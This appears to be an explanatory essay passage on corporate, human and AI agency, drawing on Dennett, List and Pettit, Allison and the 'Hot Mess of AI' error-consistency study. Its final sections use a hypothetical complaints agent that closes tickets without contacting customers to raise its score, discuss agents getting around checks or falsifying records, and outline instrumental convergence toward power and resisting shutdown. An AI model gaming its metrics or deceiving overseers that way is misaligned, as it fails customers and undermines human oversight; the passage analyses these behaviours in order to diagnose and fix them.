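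That last step is open to doubt. *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) argues that it is invalid, because a group's belief about a question can differ from its members' beliefs about that question and still be only a product of their other beliefs. In the court example, anyone who knows the procedure and how each judge answered the first two questions can calculate the verdict without attributing any beliefs to the court.

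The dilemma shows that a group's view can differ from that of most of its members, but a procedure for combining votes is not yet an agent. The case for agency is stronger if the court later relies on its answers, for example by treating this verdict as a precedent.

### Organisations as intentional systems

In *Organizations as true believers* (2002), Deborah Tollefsen applied Dennett's test to organisations and concluded that any that pass it have beliefs and desires. In *Collective intentionality and the social sciences* (2002), she argued that such attributions are literally true of certain groups. She thought that social scientists who considered only individuals would miss real patterns in how organisations behave.

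Tollefsen also suggested that such patterns arise because people who deliberate at work usually take up the organisation's point of view. A manager who would love an office in Lisbon may still argue against opening one because the company decided last year to cut costs. She reasons from the company's commitments to what it should do next. If enough of her colleagues do the same, the company's behaviour will be fairly rational even though nobody has a complete picture of it.

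In *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979), the philosopher Peter French argued that corporate agency rests on the internal decision structure that every corporation has. This structure consists of a chart of who has authority over what and a set of rules, usually contained in company policy, for recognising a decision as the company's. Suppose three directors vote to buy a mine, one because she expects a bonus, one to please the chairman and one because he wants to go home. If they followed the procedure and the purchase fits the company's policy of securing its own copper, then on French's account the company bought the mine to secure its copper, even though none of the directors voted for that reason.

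Critics have objected that the official structure often doesn't reflect how people in a company reach decisions. French's rules also determine only which acts count as the company's, as the rules of football determine which kicks count as goals. They don't guarantee that those acts serve any consistent purpose. A company might follow its procedures perfectly and buy a copper mine one year, sell it at a loss the next and then buy another. Such a company would fail Tollefsen's test, because nobody could predict its next move from its supposed desire for copper.

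List's argument for taking corporate agency literally starts from social science, where economists explain what firms do by treating them as rational agents and international relations scholars often treat states the same way. As with AI systems, he counts the success of such explanations as evidence of real agency where no other explanation would work as well. He also suggests that a profit-maximising firm may fit the economists' picture of a rational, self-interested agent better than any human being does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* accepts that explanatory success is evidence for such attributions, but notes that false theories sometimes explain things well and that an attribution could be true without there being a group mind.

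The argument also doesn't apply to every group. It doesn't apply to pedestrians who happen to be on the same street, because attributing a goal to them as a group would explain nothing. List doesn't think it applies to workers on strike either. They cooperate and may share an intention, but we can explain the strike by what each worker wants.

### Whether corporate goals are shorthand

Individualists about groups say that companies are like the strikers. On their view, "Microsoft intends to increase its profits" is shorthand for a statement about its managers, directors or shareholders. They can easily explain why people find it natural to say that a company wants something, without supposing that the company has a mind.

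On the simplest version of this view, a company believes whatever most of the people in it believe. That version can make wrong predictions. Moen describes a voting procedure that would fit a firm with two departments. The engineers have the final say on whether a new product will be ready by June, and the sales staff on whether it would make money if it were. The engineers think it will be ready but won't sell. The sales staff think it would sell if it were ready but don't expect it to be. Every employee therefore expects the launch to lose money, but the firm combines the engineers' answer about June with the sales staff's answer about money and goes ahead.

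Someone who polled the employees would predict no launch, whereas someone who treated the firm as an agent that believes its own reports would predict one. Moen thinks instead that we have to look at the members to understand the firm, because we would not expect a rational agent to adopt a belief that all its well-informed members reject. But each department was well informed about only one of the questions. If both were right about their own subject, the launch will make money, and the firm will have reached the right conclusion even though all its employees were wrong.

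Moen's main objection, which is harder to answer, concerns members who vote dishonestly. Judge B thinks that there was a contract but that the defendant didn't break it. If she votes that way, the court will hold him liable, which she believes is unjust. If she votes instead that there was no contract, she and Judge C form a majority, and he goes free. The court's official position is then that there was no contract, although two of its three judges believe there was. An observer who expected a rational court to follow the evidence would have predicted the wrong position. To predict the right one, the observer would have needed to know what Judge B wanted.

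List and Pettit discussed this problem themselves. They showed that nobody can gain by lying if the group settles each question independently of the others and extra support for an answer never makes the group drop it. But the court can't settle liability independently of the contract. They also suggested changing what the members care about, so that a judge would rather answer each question truthfully than secure the verdict she favours, but admitted that this would be difficult. Moen concludes that group agency depends on unrealistically honest members, and that the intentional stance is less reliable with groups than with individuals.

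He may well be right about the reliability, but that doesn't show that groups are not agents. Moen compares a political party with a woman called Linda. The party denies that greenhouse gases cause global warming because two of its three members don't want it to support cuts in emissions. Given the opinions Moen assigns them, those two would have got their way by voting honestly, though they might lie in case somebody changes their mind. Linda denies the same thing because she doesn't want to consume less. The party and Linda look much alike from outside, since each rejects good evidence for an unwelcome conclusion.

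Moen treats the party and Linda differently because only the party contains agents with strategies of their own. But he starts from Dennett's account, on which an internal difference matters only if it affects how well we can predict behaviour. This difference might, because the party, unlike Linda, has members who can retire. If one of the two does, the party could accept the science the next day, without any new evidence or any change in its aims.

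A more careful individualist considers the rules as well as the members' opinions. She would predict the product launch, because she knows that each department makes the final decision on its own question. No single decision will then distinguish her view from List and Pettit's. The two views differ more clearly when the people and the rules change.

Suppose an airline has been selling very cheap tickets on one route to drive out a rival. The managers who planned this leave, and a regulator forbids the low fares. If the aim belonged only to those managers, or if the airline was only following a pricing rule, the campaign should end. But suppose the new managers find the old plans and start offering free baggage and double loyalty points on the same route. We could have predicted something like this from the airline's goal without knowing who the new managers were. The individualist could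 explain it afterwards, one manager at a time, and might discover that the airline pays everybody in that office a bonus when the rival loses passengers. That would be a good explanation, but it wouldn't refute the explanation based on the airline's goal, just as the chess program's low score didn't refute the claim that it wanted to keep the rook.

### Three explanations of one blockade

In October 1962, an American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. President Kennedy's government considered bombing the sites, invading the island or relying on diplomacy, but decided on a naval blockade. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the political scientist Graham Allison (1968) explained this decision in three ways.

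His first model treats the United States as a single rational actor that wanted the missiles out of Cuba without a nuclear war. Doing nothing would have left the missiles there, and bombing them would have killed Soviet soldiers. A blockade showed that the government was serious and left the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, time to back down. This is an explanation from the intentional stance, with the whole country as the agent.

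The model of organisational process looks at what the government's departments could do and were used to doing. The president could choose only among the options they had prepared. When his advisers asked about a small, precise air strike, the air force offered a large one and would not promise that it would destroy every missile. The navy knew how to run a blockade. Routines also affected the timing, since a dispute between the air force and the CIA over who should fly the spy plane delayed the discovery of the missiles. This explanation comes closer to the design stance.

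The model of bureaucratic politics describes bargaining among officials who wanted different things. The military chiefs pressed for an air strike. The president's brother Robert compared a surprise attack to Pearl Harbor, and others doubted that the missiles changed the military balance much. More of them could accept a blockade than any other option. Allison, as quoted by the summary site Wikisum, wrote that such decisions result from "compromise, coalition, competition, and confusion among government officials". On this account, the officials are agents but the government isn't.

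The airline that dropped a route can be explained in the same three ways:

| Model | The blockade | The airline's route | What could have changed the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational actor | The United States wanted the missiles out without a war. | The airline wanted to starve a rival's hub of passengers. | Different goals or different information |
| Organisational process | The navy had a workable plan and the air force didn't. | A planning rule cut the route because it flew half empty. | Different routines |
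| Bureaucratic politics | The officials could agree on a blockade. | The manager of the route gave it up in exchange for new aircraft. | Different people in the room |

Allison and Zelikow's *Essence of Decision* (1999), the revised edition of Allison's book based on this work, presents the models as different images of the same reality. This is partly true, since even a rational government has to use the navy it has, and its officials have to agree on something. But the models have different implications for what would have happened under other circumstances. If the decision depended on Robert Kennedy being in the room, we could not have predicted it from American interests alone.

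The Cuban missile crisis happened only once, so nobody can observe how it would have gone without him. The historian Barton Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, complained that even the revised edition neither explains the crisis nor resolves some of the original's conceptual problems.

Allison's evidence came from governments. Defense.info's *Crisis Management and Decision-Making* says he and Zelikow thought their models also applied to decisions within organisations, especially those in unpredictable surroundings. Firms have routines and office politics too, but they differ from governments in some ways. A chief executive can usually close a department, while a president can't easily close the air force. A firm that keeps choosing badly may also go bankrupt. Firms are easier to test as well. An airline decides every season which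 routes to fly, so a researcher can check whether it still drops half-empty routes after the planning rule or the route manager has changed.

### Choices without stable goals

All three of Allison's models assume that some person or department is working on the problem. Cohen, March and Olsen (1972), in *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, described "organized anarchies", organisations in which this often isn't true. People in them don't have clear or consistent preferences, nobody fully understands how the organisation gets its results, and the people taking part in decisions keep changing. Universities were their main example, but they thought any organisation is partly like this some of the time.

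In Cohen and colleagues' model, a decision is like a bin into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they happen to have. The solutions may have existed long before the problems. The course notes *Garbage Can* quote Cohen and colleagues on "solutions looking for issues to which they might be the answer". The outcome depends on what is in the bin at the time and on who is there to deal with it.

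Suppose the head of technology at a chain of shops has wanted warehouse robots for years. One winter a warehouse burns down, customers are complaining about late deliveries, and the finance director, who thinks robots are a waste of money, is busy with a merger. The board buys the robots, and the minutes record that it did so to speed up deliveries. If the fire had happened six months later, the same people with the same wishes might have rebuilt the warehouse as it was. Anyone who concluded from the minutes that the company cares about fast deliveries would also expect it to hire more drivers, and would probably be wrong.

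Cohen and colleagues turned the idea into a computer simulation with ten decisions, twenty problems and ten decision-makers, which ran for twenty steps. They varied how much energy people had, which problems they could bring to which decisions, and who could take part. In the simulation, people usually made decisions without solving the problems, either before anyone had raised them or after the problems had moved to another decision.

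The podcast Talking About Organizations describes the program as an exploration of an idea that might apply to real organisations, not as an empirical study. The program shows that busy people can produce a steady stream of decisions without a common goal, but not how many companies work this way. It also gives a reason to distrust official explanations of single decisions, because minutes written afterwards can make an accident of timing look like the pursuit of a goal.

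### What gives a firm more or less agency

Unified control makes a firm more coherent, but it doesn't always give the firm more agency of its own. If one owner decides everything, we can predict the firm very well from her goals, but List and Pettit would say that the goals are only hers. At the other extreme, a firm whose departments never coordinate has no common goal to attribute to it. The best candidates for corporate agency are firms between these extremes, where many people contribute information and a mechanism such as a board or a budget process reconciles it.

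Consistent records help because the discursive dilemma can also arise over time. A board might vote in January to open a factory, in March never to borrow money, and in June to buy machines that it could pay for only with a loan. The majority might be slightly different each time. Good minutes and accounts let somebody point out in June that these decisions conflict. A firm that never consults its records has a memory in roughly the sense in which the man with the unreadable encyclopedia has information. Even when somebody does point out the conflict, the records make a difference only if the board then changes one of its decisions.

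Routines make a firm easier to predict, but we can often make those predictions from the design stance. An airline can cut every half-empty route without having a goal, just as Dung's commuter can drive to the office on a Sunday without a reason. Changing a routine because it has stopped working is evidence of the firm's agency. If the rule starts to cut routes that bring passengers to the airline's most profitable flights, an airline that wants profit should notice and rewrite the rule.

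List argues that disagreement inside a group doesn't count against its agency, provided that we still need to treat the group as an agent to explain what it does overall. Two directors can quarrel about how to win customers while both accept that the firm should win them. But if the firm changes direction whenever one of them is on holiday, we would do better to predict the directors than the firm. A company can differ in this respect from one subject to another. A supermarket may respond to a rival's prices within hours, whoever is on duty, and still have no settled policy on where to build its next shop.

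Market pressure is the hardest feature to interpret. Competition can bankrupt firms that waste money, which gives managers a reason to settle their disputes and aim at profit. But the surviving firms would be thrifty even if nobody aimed at anything. They would then be like Dennett's Darwinian creatures, whose fixed responses happen to suit the conditions in which others died out. If competition leaves only one price at which a firm can survive, we can predict that price from the market without asking what the firm wants. We could learn more by watching a firm after its last competitor closes, when wasting money no longer threatens its survival. Its costs should stay low if it had been aiming at profit, and rise if only competition had kept them down.

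## How much agency individual people have, and how the three kinds compare

Philosophers usually take people as the standard example of an agent, then ask whether a firm or a chess program has enough in common with them. But people are not always good examples. Someone who decides to go to bed early and then watches television until two in the morning seems no more settled in her goals than a firm whose directors keep overruling each other.

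### Whether a person's choices fit together

Economists can test whether someone's choices are consistent without asking her what she wants. Their method, called revealed preference, assumes that if she buys one basket of goods when she could have had another for less, she prefers the one she bought. Suppose a woman spends £10 on fruit on each of two days:

| | Apples cost | Pears cost | She buys | The other day's basket would cost |
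|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | £2 | £1 | 4 apples, 2 pears | £8 |
| Tuesday | £1 | £2 | 2 apples, 4 pears | £8 |

On each day she could have saved £2 by buying the other day's basket, so Monday's choice suggests she prefers Monday's basket and Tuesday's choice suggests she prefers Tuesday's. No single ranking of the baskets explains both choices. If the prices kept alternating, a trader could buy each basket on the day it cost £8 and sell it to her for £10 on the other day.

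Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, looked for contradictions like this in the choices of 1,182 adults, recruited at random from a panel that represents the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each person chose 25 times, online, how to divide points between a blue account and a red one. A sloping line on the screen showed the possible divisions. Points in one account usually cost more than points in the other, and the prices changed every time. The computer then picked one account at random, and only the points in that account counted. At the end, each person received one euro for every four points that counted in one of the 25 rounds.

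The test also detects circular preferences among three or more choices. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if a set of choices like these contains no contradiction, the person always chose the best available option on some fixed scale of value. McGregor and colleagues showed that any behaviour can be interpreted as optimal for some goal, but people can fail this test because it allows only goals about the number of points in the two accounts.

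Each person received a score between 0 and 1, roughly the share of her budget she didn't waste through inconsistency. The woman buying fruit would score 0.8, because her contradiction disappears only if we overlook savings of up to a fifth of her money. The Dutch participants averaged 0.881. Choi and colleagues report that 22.8% made no contradictory choices and 45.2% scored above 0.95, a threshold the economist Hal Varian had suggested for counting someone as consistent. They also simulated 25,000 people choosing at random, who averaged 0.659. If we count random choice as 0 and perfect consistency as 1, the average participant scores about 0.65.

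Younger, better-educated and better-off people scored higher on average. Participants under 35 averaged 0.920 and those aged 65 or over 0.843. Participants with high education averaged 0.899 and those with low education 0.863. But scores varied much more within each group than the averages did between groups. A quarter of the youngest group scored 0.881 or less, and half of the oldest group scored 0.882 or more.

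The score also seems to reflect something outside the experiment. After allowing for income, education, occupation and family structure, Choi and colleagues found that a household had 15 to 19 percent more wealth when the person in charge of its finances scored one standard deviation higher. They interpreted this as evidence of a general ability to make good decisions, though a correlation can't establish that consistency made anyone richer.

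A low score can have several causes. The person may have miscalculated, used a shortcut that worked badly on some of the lines, or changed her mind about risk halfway through, in which case she had two consistent sets of preferences, one after the other. A high score is also ambiguous. Someone who put every point in the blue account would score a perfect 1, although she would often be buying the more expensive points for no reason. Only 29 people did almost exactly this, but a device with no agency could get a perfect score the same way. The two accounts were equally likely to pay out, so swapping their colours shouldn't matter to a sensible chooser. When Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each choice to the data, the average score fell from 0.881 to 0.733. They therefore regard consistency as necessary but not sufficient for good decisions.

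### Reasons for choices that people did not make

We also expect people to know what they chose and why. Johansson, Hall and colleagues tested this with a card trick in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005). They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face. In three of the pairs, the experimenter had hidden a copy of the other face behind each picture. After the participant chose, he laid the pictures face down, slid the copy of the rejected face across the table while his sleeve covered the chosen picture, and asked the participant to pick it up and explain the choice.

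The participants noticed the switch at once in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Including the switches they said afterwards that they had noticed raises the figure to at most 26%. They did no better when the two faces looked quite different. Johansson and colleagues called this failure to notice choice blindness.

Most participants gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. Some reasons could only be about the substituted face, as when someone who had picked a blonde woman said he liked her dark hair. Others could only be about the face originally chosen, as when someone mentioned a smile although the woman in the photograph looked solemn. Raters who didn't know which pictures had been switched judged the explanations for switched and unswitched pictures to be equally confident, detailed and emotional.

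Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews after the experiment had ruled out the possibility that people noticed the switches but were too polite to say so. He and his colleagues had also run earlier versions on a computer, with no experimenter to be polite to, and people detected between 19% and 37% of the switches. In one of these, eye tracking confirmed that they had looked at the pictures both before and after choosing.

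The experiment's implications are limited. The choice had no consequences for the participants, and they had no reason to expect a trick. Johansson and colleagues were sure that most of them would have caught the switches immediately if asked to look for them. People probably do notice when they order fish and get steak. The participants also had a preference and acted on it by pointing to the face they liked. They went wrong in checking what they received and in explaining themselves. *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection* (Vogel, 2024) also uses choice blindness to study how introspection can fail without our awareness.

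For someone taking the intentional stance, this is mainly a reason to give less weight to what people say about their motives. A person may put her explanation together afterwards, like the minutes of a board meeting, and she may believe it. It would be more useful to know whether the participants' preferences were stable, for example whether they would choose the same face a week later, but Johansson and colleagues didn't ask anyone to choose from the same pair twice.

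### When we stop describing someone as an agent

We don't explain some movements, such as the knee-jerk reflex, by a person's goals at all. Sleepwalking is less clear-cut. A man who walks downstairs in his sleep may avoid the furniture and unlock the front door, so something is guiding him. But he may then walk barefoot into the snow, and his wife could predict his route better from where he usually goes than from what he wants.

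Compulsion is different again. A man who feels compelled to wash his hands forty times a day will go to great trouble to find a sink, so his desire to wash them predicts a lot of what he does. But showing him that his hands are clean doesn't stop him. He may even agree and wash them anyway. His goals and beliefs explain how he gets to the sink, but we may need another kind of explanation for why he keeps going back.

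In his 1962 essay *Freedom and Resentment*, the philosopher P. F. Strawson contrasted engaging with people and managing them. When we engage with someone, we resent her insults and feel grateful for her help, because we think they show how she feels about us. When we take what Strawson called the objective attitude, we step back from such feelings and regard her as someone to be "treated or managed", as lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare put it. An Open University guide distinguishes two groups of people we excuse. Some are normally responsible for what they do but weren't at the time, which would include the sleepwalker. Others are not fully responsible because of who or how they are, such as young children and addicts.

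Strawson was concerned with whether we hold somebody answerable, and Dennett with whether goals and beliefs predict behaviour, so we can manage people while still treating them as agents in Dennett's sense. A mother who gets her two-year-old into the bath by promising him a toy boat is managing him, and her method works only because she knows what he wants. Conversely, a chess player can treat a program as an agent without resenting it for taking her queen. The MIT notes include people with severe depression among those towards whom we take the objective attitude, but a man with severe depression may still have good reasons for most of what he does, and his friends can still argue with him about them.

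### How much irrationality the stance can absorb

Dennett warned against thinking people are either perfectly rational or not rational at all, and his method allows for a person's weaknesses. But if the predictor can explain every failed prediction by adding another weakness, nothing the person does can count against the stance.

Random slips do the least damage to predictions based on goals. A mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time is still much easier to predict if we know it wants cheese. Regular mistakes also do little harm once the predictor knows about them, as with the chess program that looks only three moves ahead. A long list of unrelated exceptions does the most damage. Dennett's test for patterns suggests that describing a man's behaviour by his goals stops being worthwhile when the exceptions take as long to list as the behaviour itself, or when a simpler description does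 just as well.

This can happen in one part of a person's life and not in others. Suppose Tom gives up smoking every January and starts again by February. After five years, his wife predicts what he will do in February from what he did in past years. But if the corner shop closes down, she will expect him to walk to the petrol station for his cigarettes, although he has never done so. She can still predict his behaviour very well from his desire for a cigarette, but no longer from his resolution.

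The Dutch experiment also shows why we shouldn't draw conclusions about a whole person from one task. The lowest-scoring tenth of participants scored 0.676 or less, about the same as someone choosing at random. Yet they had all read the instructions and completed 25 rounds, which someone behaving at random would be unlikely to do. A single bad mistake can also lower the score a lot. For the average participant, throwing out two or three of the 25 choices would have removed every contradiction.

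### A survey that ranked all three kinds

People are only partly consistent, and in 2023 the machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein published a small survey comparing their consistency with that of firms and AI systems. He was questioning the assumption that a highly intelligent AI would pursue one goal relentlessly. People seemed to him the most intelligent creatures on the planet, but also a "hot mess" of changing aims and self-sabotage. He suspected that things generally become less coherent as they become more intelligent.

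Four volunteers drew up lists of AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five volunteers then ranked all 60 entries by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Sohl-Dickstein phrased the coherence question in three ways: how well a single fixed goal explained the thing's behaviour, how well the behaviour fitted a consistent set of goals, and how little it undermined itself. He didn't tell the volunteers what he expected to find.

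Among living creatures (including people), among organisations and among AI models, those ranked as more intelligent were ranked as less coherent on average. When Sohl-Dickstein compared the three groups, AI models came out as far less coherent than living creatures of about the same intelligence. The relationship between intelligence and coherence was also different for organisations, and he wondered whether their internal rules might let many people pursue a more coherent goal than one person can. But at least one volunteer had ranked every organisation as more intelligent than every individual, because organisations consist of people and the volunteer had no other way to compare them.

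The survey is weak evidence, and Sohl-Dickstein called it a pilot. It had only 14 participants, who all knew him personally, had a PhD or were working towards one, and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Participants largely agreed about intelligence, but the six who judged coherence disagreed widely, even though they had all read the same question. He reports that the trends were larger than the statistical uncertainty, but if the six understood the question differently, it isn't clear what their average measures.

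The result may also reflect what observers can understand. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that crows might be as coherent as sea anemones, but that we understand less of what crows do. Someone who doesn't know that crows store food might watch one bury a nut, dig it up and bury it again, and conclude that it has no consistent goal. Even an observer who understood everything might rank simple things as more coherent, because something with only one behavior can't act inconsistently.

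Another possible explanation for the organisations is that volunteers tended to think of famous ones. A company that is neither clever nor well coordinated is unlikely to become famous, so most of those that came to mind probably had at least one of these strengths. Among such companies, the less clever ones would tend to be better coordinated, even if the two qualities were unrelated among companies in general.

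A less coherent system may still be more effective. Sohl-Dickstein described effectiveness as roughly a system's total ability multiplied by the share of that ability it uses coherently. A system with ten times another's ability would therefore be about five times as effective, even if it used only half as large a share coherently.

He proposed replacing opinions with measurements. A researcher could estimate how much of an organism's time or food goes on activities that don't directly help it to survive or reproduce, or how much of an organisation's money or staff time doesn't serve its mission. Some of her decisions would be debatable, such as whether a charity's fundraising serves its mission. Her estimates would also measure something different from what the Dutch experiment measured. A woman who spends all her spare time playing the piano would look incoherent by the standard of survival,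 although her choices might all fit a single ranking with the piano first.

The AI models in the survey date from before people commonly gave language models tools and left them to work through long tasks. A 2026 follow-up study measured how consistent newer models' errors were instead of asking for opinions.

### An AI agent, a firm and a person

The table compares a language model that uses tools, an ordinary company and a healthy adult. Entries marked "evidence" rest on a study or a well-established fact, and those marked "judgement" rest on examples and argument.

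| | AI agent | Firm | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal stability | Keeps to a simple goal when the layout of a task changes (evidence), but a new instruction can replace the goal (judgement) | Can keep a goal after its whole staff has changed, or lose it when one manager leaves (judgement) | Makes mostly consistent choices in one sitting (evidence) and keeps some goals for decades (judgement) |
| Unity of control | One set of weights can run many separate conversations with different instructions (evidence) | Departments may pull in different directions unless a board or budget reconciles them (judgement) | One body carries out every decision (evidence), though its owner may have conflicting aims (judgement) |
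| Planning | Carries out tasks with many steps but often doesn't use its full ability (evidence) | Makes budgets and contracts that run for years (judgement) | Can plan decades ahead but doesn't always follow the plan (judgement) |
| Self-maintenance | Depends on people to build it, run it and pay for it (evidence) | Pays its costs and replaces its staff, but only through what people do (evidence) | Has a body that repairs itself and needs food (evidence) |
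| Response to reasons | Can use new information, but its choices can be inconsistent even when the question stays the same (evidence) | Can change a bad rule if someone with authority notices (judgement) | Can weigh reasons and reject them (judgement), but sometimes gives reasons for choices never made (evidence) |

The entries for firms rest mostly on judgement. Allison studied a government, Cohen and colleagues simulated their organisations, and List and Pettit's argument concerns what voting procedures can do, not how often companies use them. There are more experiments on AI agents, but many used small artificial tasks and models that developers have since replaced.

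The three rank differently on different rows of the table. A person responds to reasons better than a present-day AI agent and maintains herself without anyone running her, but the AI agent may stick to a dull task longer than she would. A firm can pursue a goal for a century, which no person can. Dung's rule therefore gives no clear winner, and which row matters most depends on the purpose. Someone signing a thirty-year lease will care most about whether the other party's goals will last, but how the other party responds to reasons will matter more to someone contesting an unfair decision.

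A fairer comparison would give all three the same task, such as the 25 choices between blue and red points, but the researcher would still have to decide exactly what she was testing. If she put all 25 questions to a language model in one conversation, it could use its earlier answers, and a high score might show only that the conversation was consistent. To test the model more generally, she would have to start a new conversation for each question. To test the firm and not just its current employees, she would have to replace the people making the choices partway through.

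## Whether a misbehaving AI system has a wrong goal or no goal

When somebody breaks a promise, we want to know whether he changed his mind or forgot. The same question arises when an AI system misbehaves. Suppose a shop uses an AI agent to handle complaints and scores it on how many it closes each day. The manager discovers that the agent has marked forty complaints as settled without contacting the customers. One engineer thinks it wants a high score and has found an easy way to get one. Another thinks it misreads the dates on old complaints and concludes they are finished. A third thinks it becomes unreliable when its list is long.

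The three engineers would fix the agent differently. If it wants a high score, the manager has to change what it aims at, for example by scoring it on how few customers complain again. If it misreads dates, somebody has to correct how it reads them. If it is erratic, the shop could run three copies and close a complaint only when all three agree.

Checks and permissions help in all three cases, but they have to be much better if the agent has a wrong goal, because it may try to get around them.

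### Four tests

The engineers can settle their disagreement by experiment, because their explanations predict different results:

| | It wants a high score | It misreads dates | It is erratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the run | It usually closes the complaint early | It closes old complaints early every time, but not new ones | It sometimes closes the complaint early, with no pattern |
| Block the route by removing the "settled" button | It finds another way to get the complaint off its list | It leaves the complaint open | It leaves the complaint open or makes some unrelated mistake |
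| Remove the incentive by no longer counting closed complaints | It stops closing complaints early | It carries on | It carries on |
| Vary the wording of the complaint | It behaves as before | It behaves as before unless the date changes | Its behaviour changes unpredictably |

Each of these tests can mislead. An error that occurs in every run may come from a fixed fault rather than a goal, like a bug that makes a chess program push a pawn whenever the clock reaches a certain second. A goal may also produce only occasional errors, since a cashier who wants to steal may do so only when nobody is watching the till.

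When the engineers block one route and the agent finds another, they have to look at what it achieves by the new one. If it can't use the button and telephones the customer instead, it is persisting in its job, which is what the shop is paying for. If it moves the complaint to a colleague's list, it looks more interested in its score.

Removing the incentive works only if the engineers have identified the right one. Training may also have left the agent with a habit that persists without the reward, as with the model that kept picking up a useless key. Changing the wording can also give the agent new information. If the new version mentions an audit, the agent may behave better because it expects somebody to check.

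The agent might also have the right goal and a false belief. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) gives the example of a drone that delivers pizzas. If its map marks a motorway as the customer's address, it will deliver the pizza to the motorway. The drone may be very good at finding new routes there when something blocks the first one, so the blocking test alone would suggest a wrong goal. We can find out by correcting the map and seeing where the drone goes.

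### Why the worry about power-seeking depends on goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that some steps help with almost any goal. Whatever its goal, a system is more likely to achieve it if it stays switched on, controls more money and computers, and improves its own abilities. A system with a harmless-sounding goal might therefore try to gain power over people, and a very capable one might succeed. This idea, known as instrumental convergence, is behind much of the concern about advanced AI.

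The argument applies only to systems that have goals of their own. Selecting a system for some result doesn't make that result its goal, just as the hungry dog isn't thinking about its genetic fitness. A program that trades shares at a profit might do great damage to an economy it doesn't represent, but it would have no reason to stop its owners from switching it off.

A system can also have a goal without wanting power. Someone who wants a coffee orders one, even though ordering ten would slightly improve her chances of getting it. She does this partly to save money, but also because it doesn't occur to her to make the coffee as certain as possible. If the café has closed because of a war, she goes without coffee rather than trying to end the war. The worry about power applies only if the system has a goal large enough for power to be useful and keeps following its plan even when the plan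 becomes extreme.

It is uncertain whether training will produce such systems. A model could become extremely good at answering questions without learning to change anything in the world, much as our visual system does complicated work without wanting anything. But developers also train models on long tasks full of obstacles, where planning ahead helps. Customers will pay more for a system they can leave alone with a broad task, so developers are under commercial pressure to build the kind of system that Bostrom's argument is about.

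This makes the disagreement about the complaints agent more important than it looks. If the agent misreads dates, it has no reason to hide its errors, and a more capable replacement will probably make fewer. If it wants a high score, a more capable replacement with the same goal might falsify the records the manager checks.

### Measuring how consistent a model's errors are

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned the first of the four tests into a measurement. Sohl-Dickstein, whose survey had suggested that more intelligent things are less coherent, was one of the researchers. They gave a model the same question many times and divided its error into two parts:

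Error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely the separate answers scatter around their average. An archer whose arrows all land in one spot to the left of the target has a lot of bias and little variance. If they land all around the target, it is the other way round. Hägele and colleagues then calculated what share of the error comes from the scatter:

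Error-incoherence = variance / error

Statisticians usually calculate bias and variance by training a model several times. Hägele and colleagues instead kept each model fixed and used random sampling to vary its responses. For the multiple-choice questions, they also varied the worked examples in the prompt.

Suppose a question has four options and A is correct. We can write each answer as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the others, so A is (1, 0, 0, 0). An answer's error is the sum of its squared differences from A, which is 0 for A and 2 for any other option.

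If the model chooses B ten times out of ten, its average answer is (0, 1, 0, 0). The squared bias is 1² + 1² = 2 and the variance is 0, so the error-incoherence is 0.

If it chooses A four times and each of the others twice, its average answer is (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2). Then:

Squared bias = 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.48

Variance = 0.4 × 0.48 + 0.6 × 0.88 = 0.72

Error-incoherence = 0.72 / (0.48 + 0.72) = 0.6

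In the second line, 0.48 is the squared distance of an A from the average answer, and 0.88 is the squared distance of a B, C or D. For a set of questions, the researchers divide the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors. Their main results use a related formula based on the logarithms of probabilities, but they found the same general pattern with squared error.

The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about how a model would behave in safety-relevant situations, such as whether it would accept changes to its goals. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the software repairs, they recorded which automatic checks each attempt passed and compared the result with passing all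 of them.

The clearest result is that, on all the tasks, errors became less consistent the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took. Models reason longer about hard questions, and difficulty itself might make errors less consistent, so Hägele and colleagues also compared different runs on the same question. They divided the runs into a longer and a shorter half. Errors were considerably less consistent in the longer half, even though accuracy was about the same in both. That makes difficulty an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't establish that long reasoning makes errors less consistent, since a run may become long because the model's reasoning has already gone wrong.

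By contrast, when the models were deliberately given more room to reason, they did better and their errors became slightly more consistent, except for Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers helped more. When the researchers averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. The shop could average several answers to decide how to handle a complaint, but this wouldn't take back a rude letter the agent had already sent.

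The larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall, and on easy questions their errors were more consistent than those of the smaller models. On the hardest questions their errors tended to be less consistent, although this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to copy a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they seemed to learn where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably.

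Hägele and colleagues took this as some evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power station but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down.

The researchers made an exception for goals that developers train into a model by mistake. Part of a model's bias is the gap between what it does and what its training rewarded. The rest is the gap between what its training rewarded and what the developers wanted. The researchers believed the second gap was negligible in their tasks. Where it isn't, they worry it will come to dominate, because a better model gets closer to whatever its training rewards. A complaints agent trained to close as many complaints as possible would be an example.

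### What the measure leaves out

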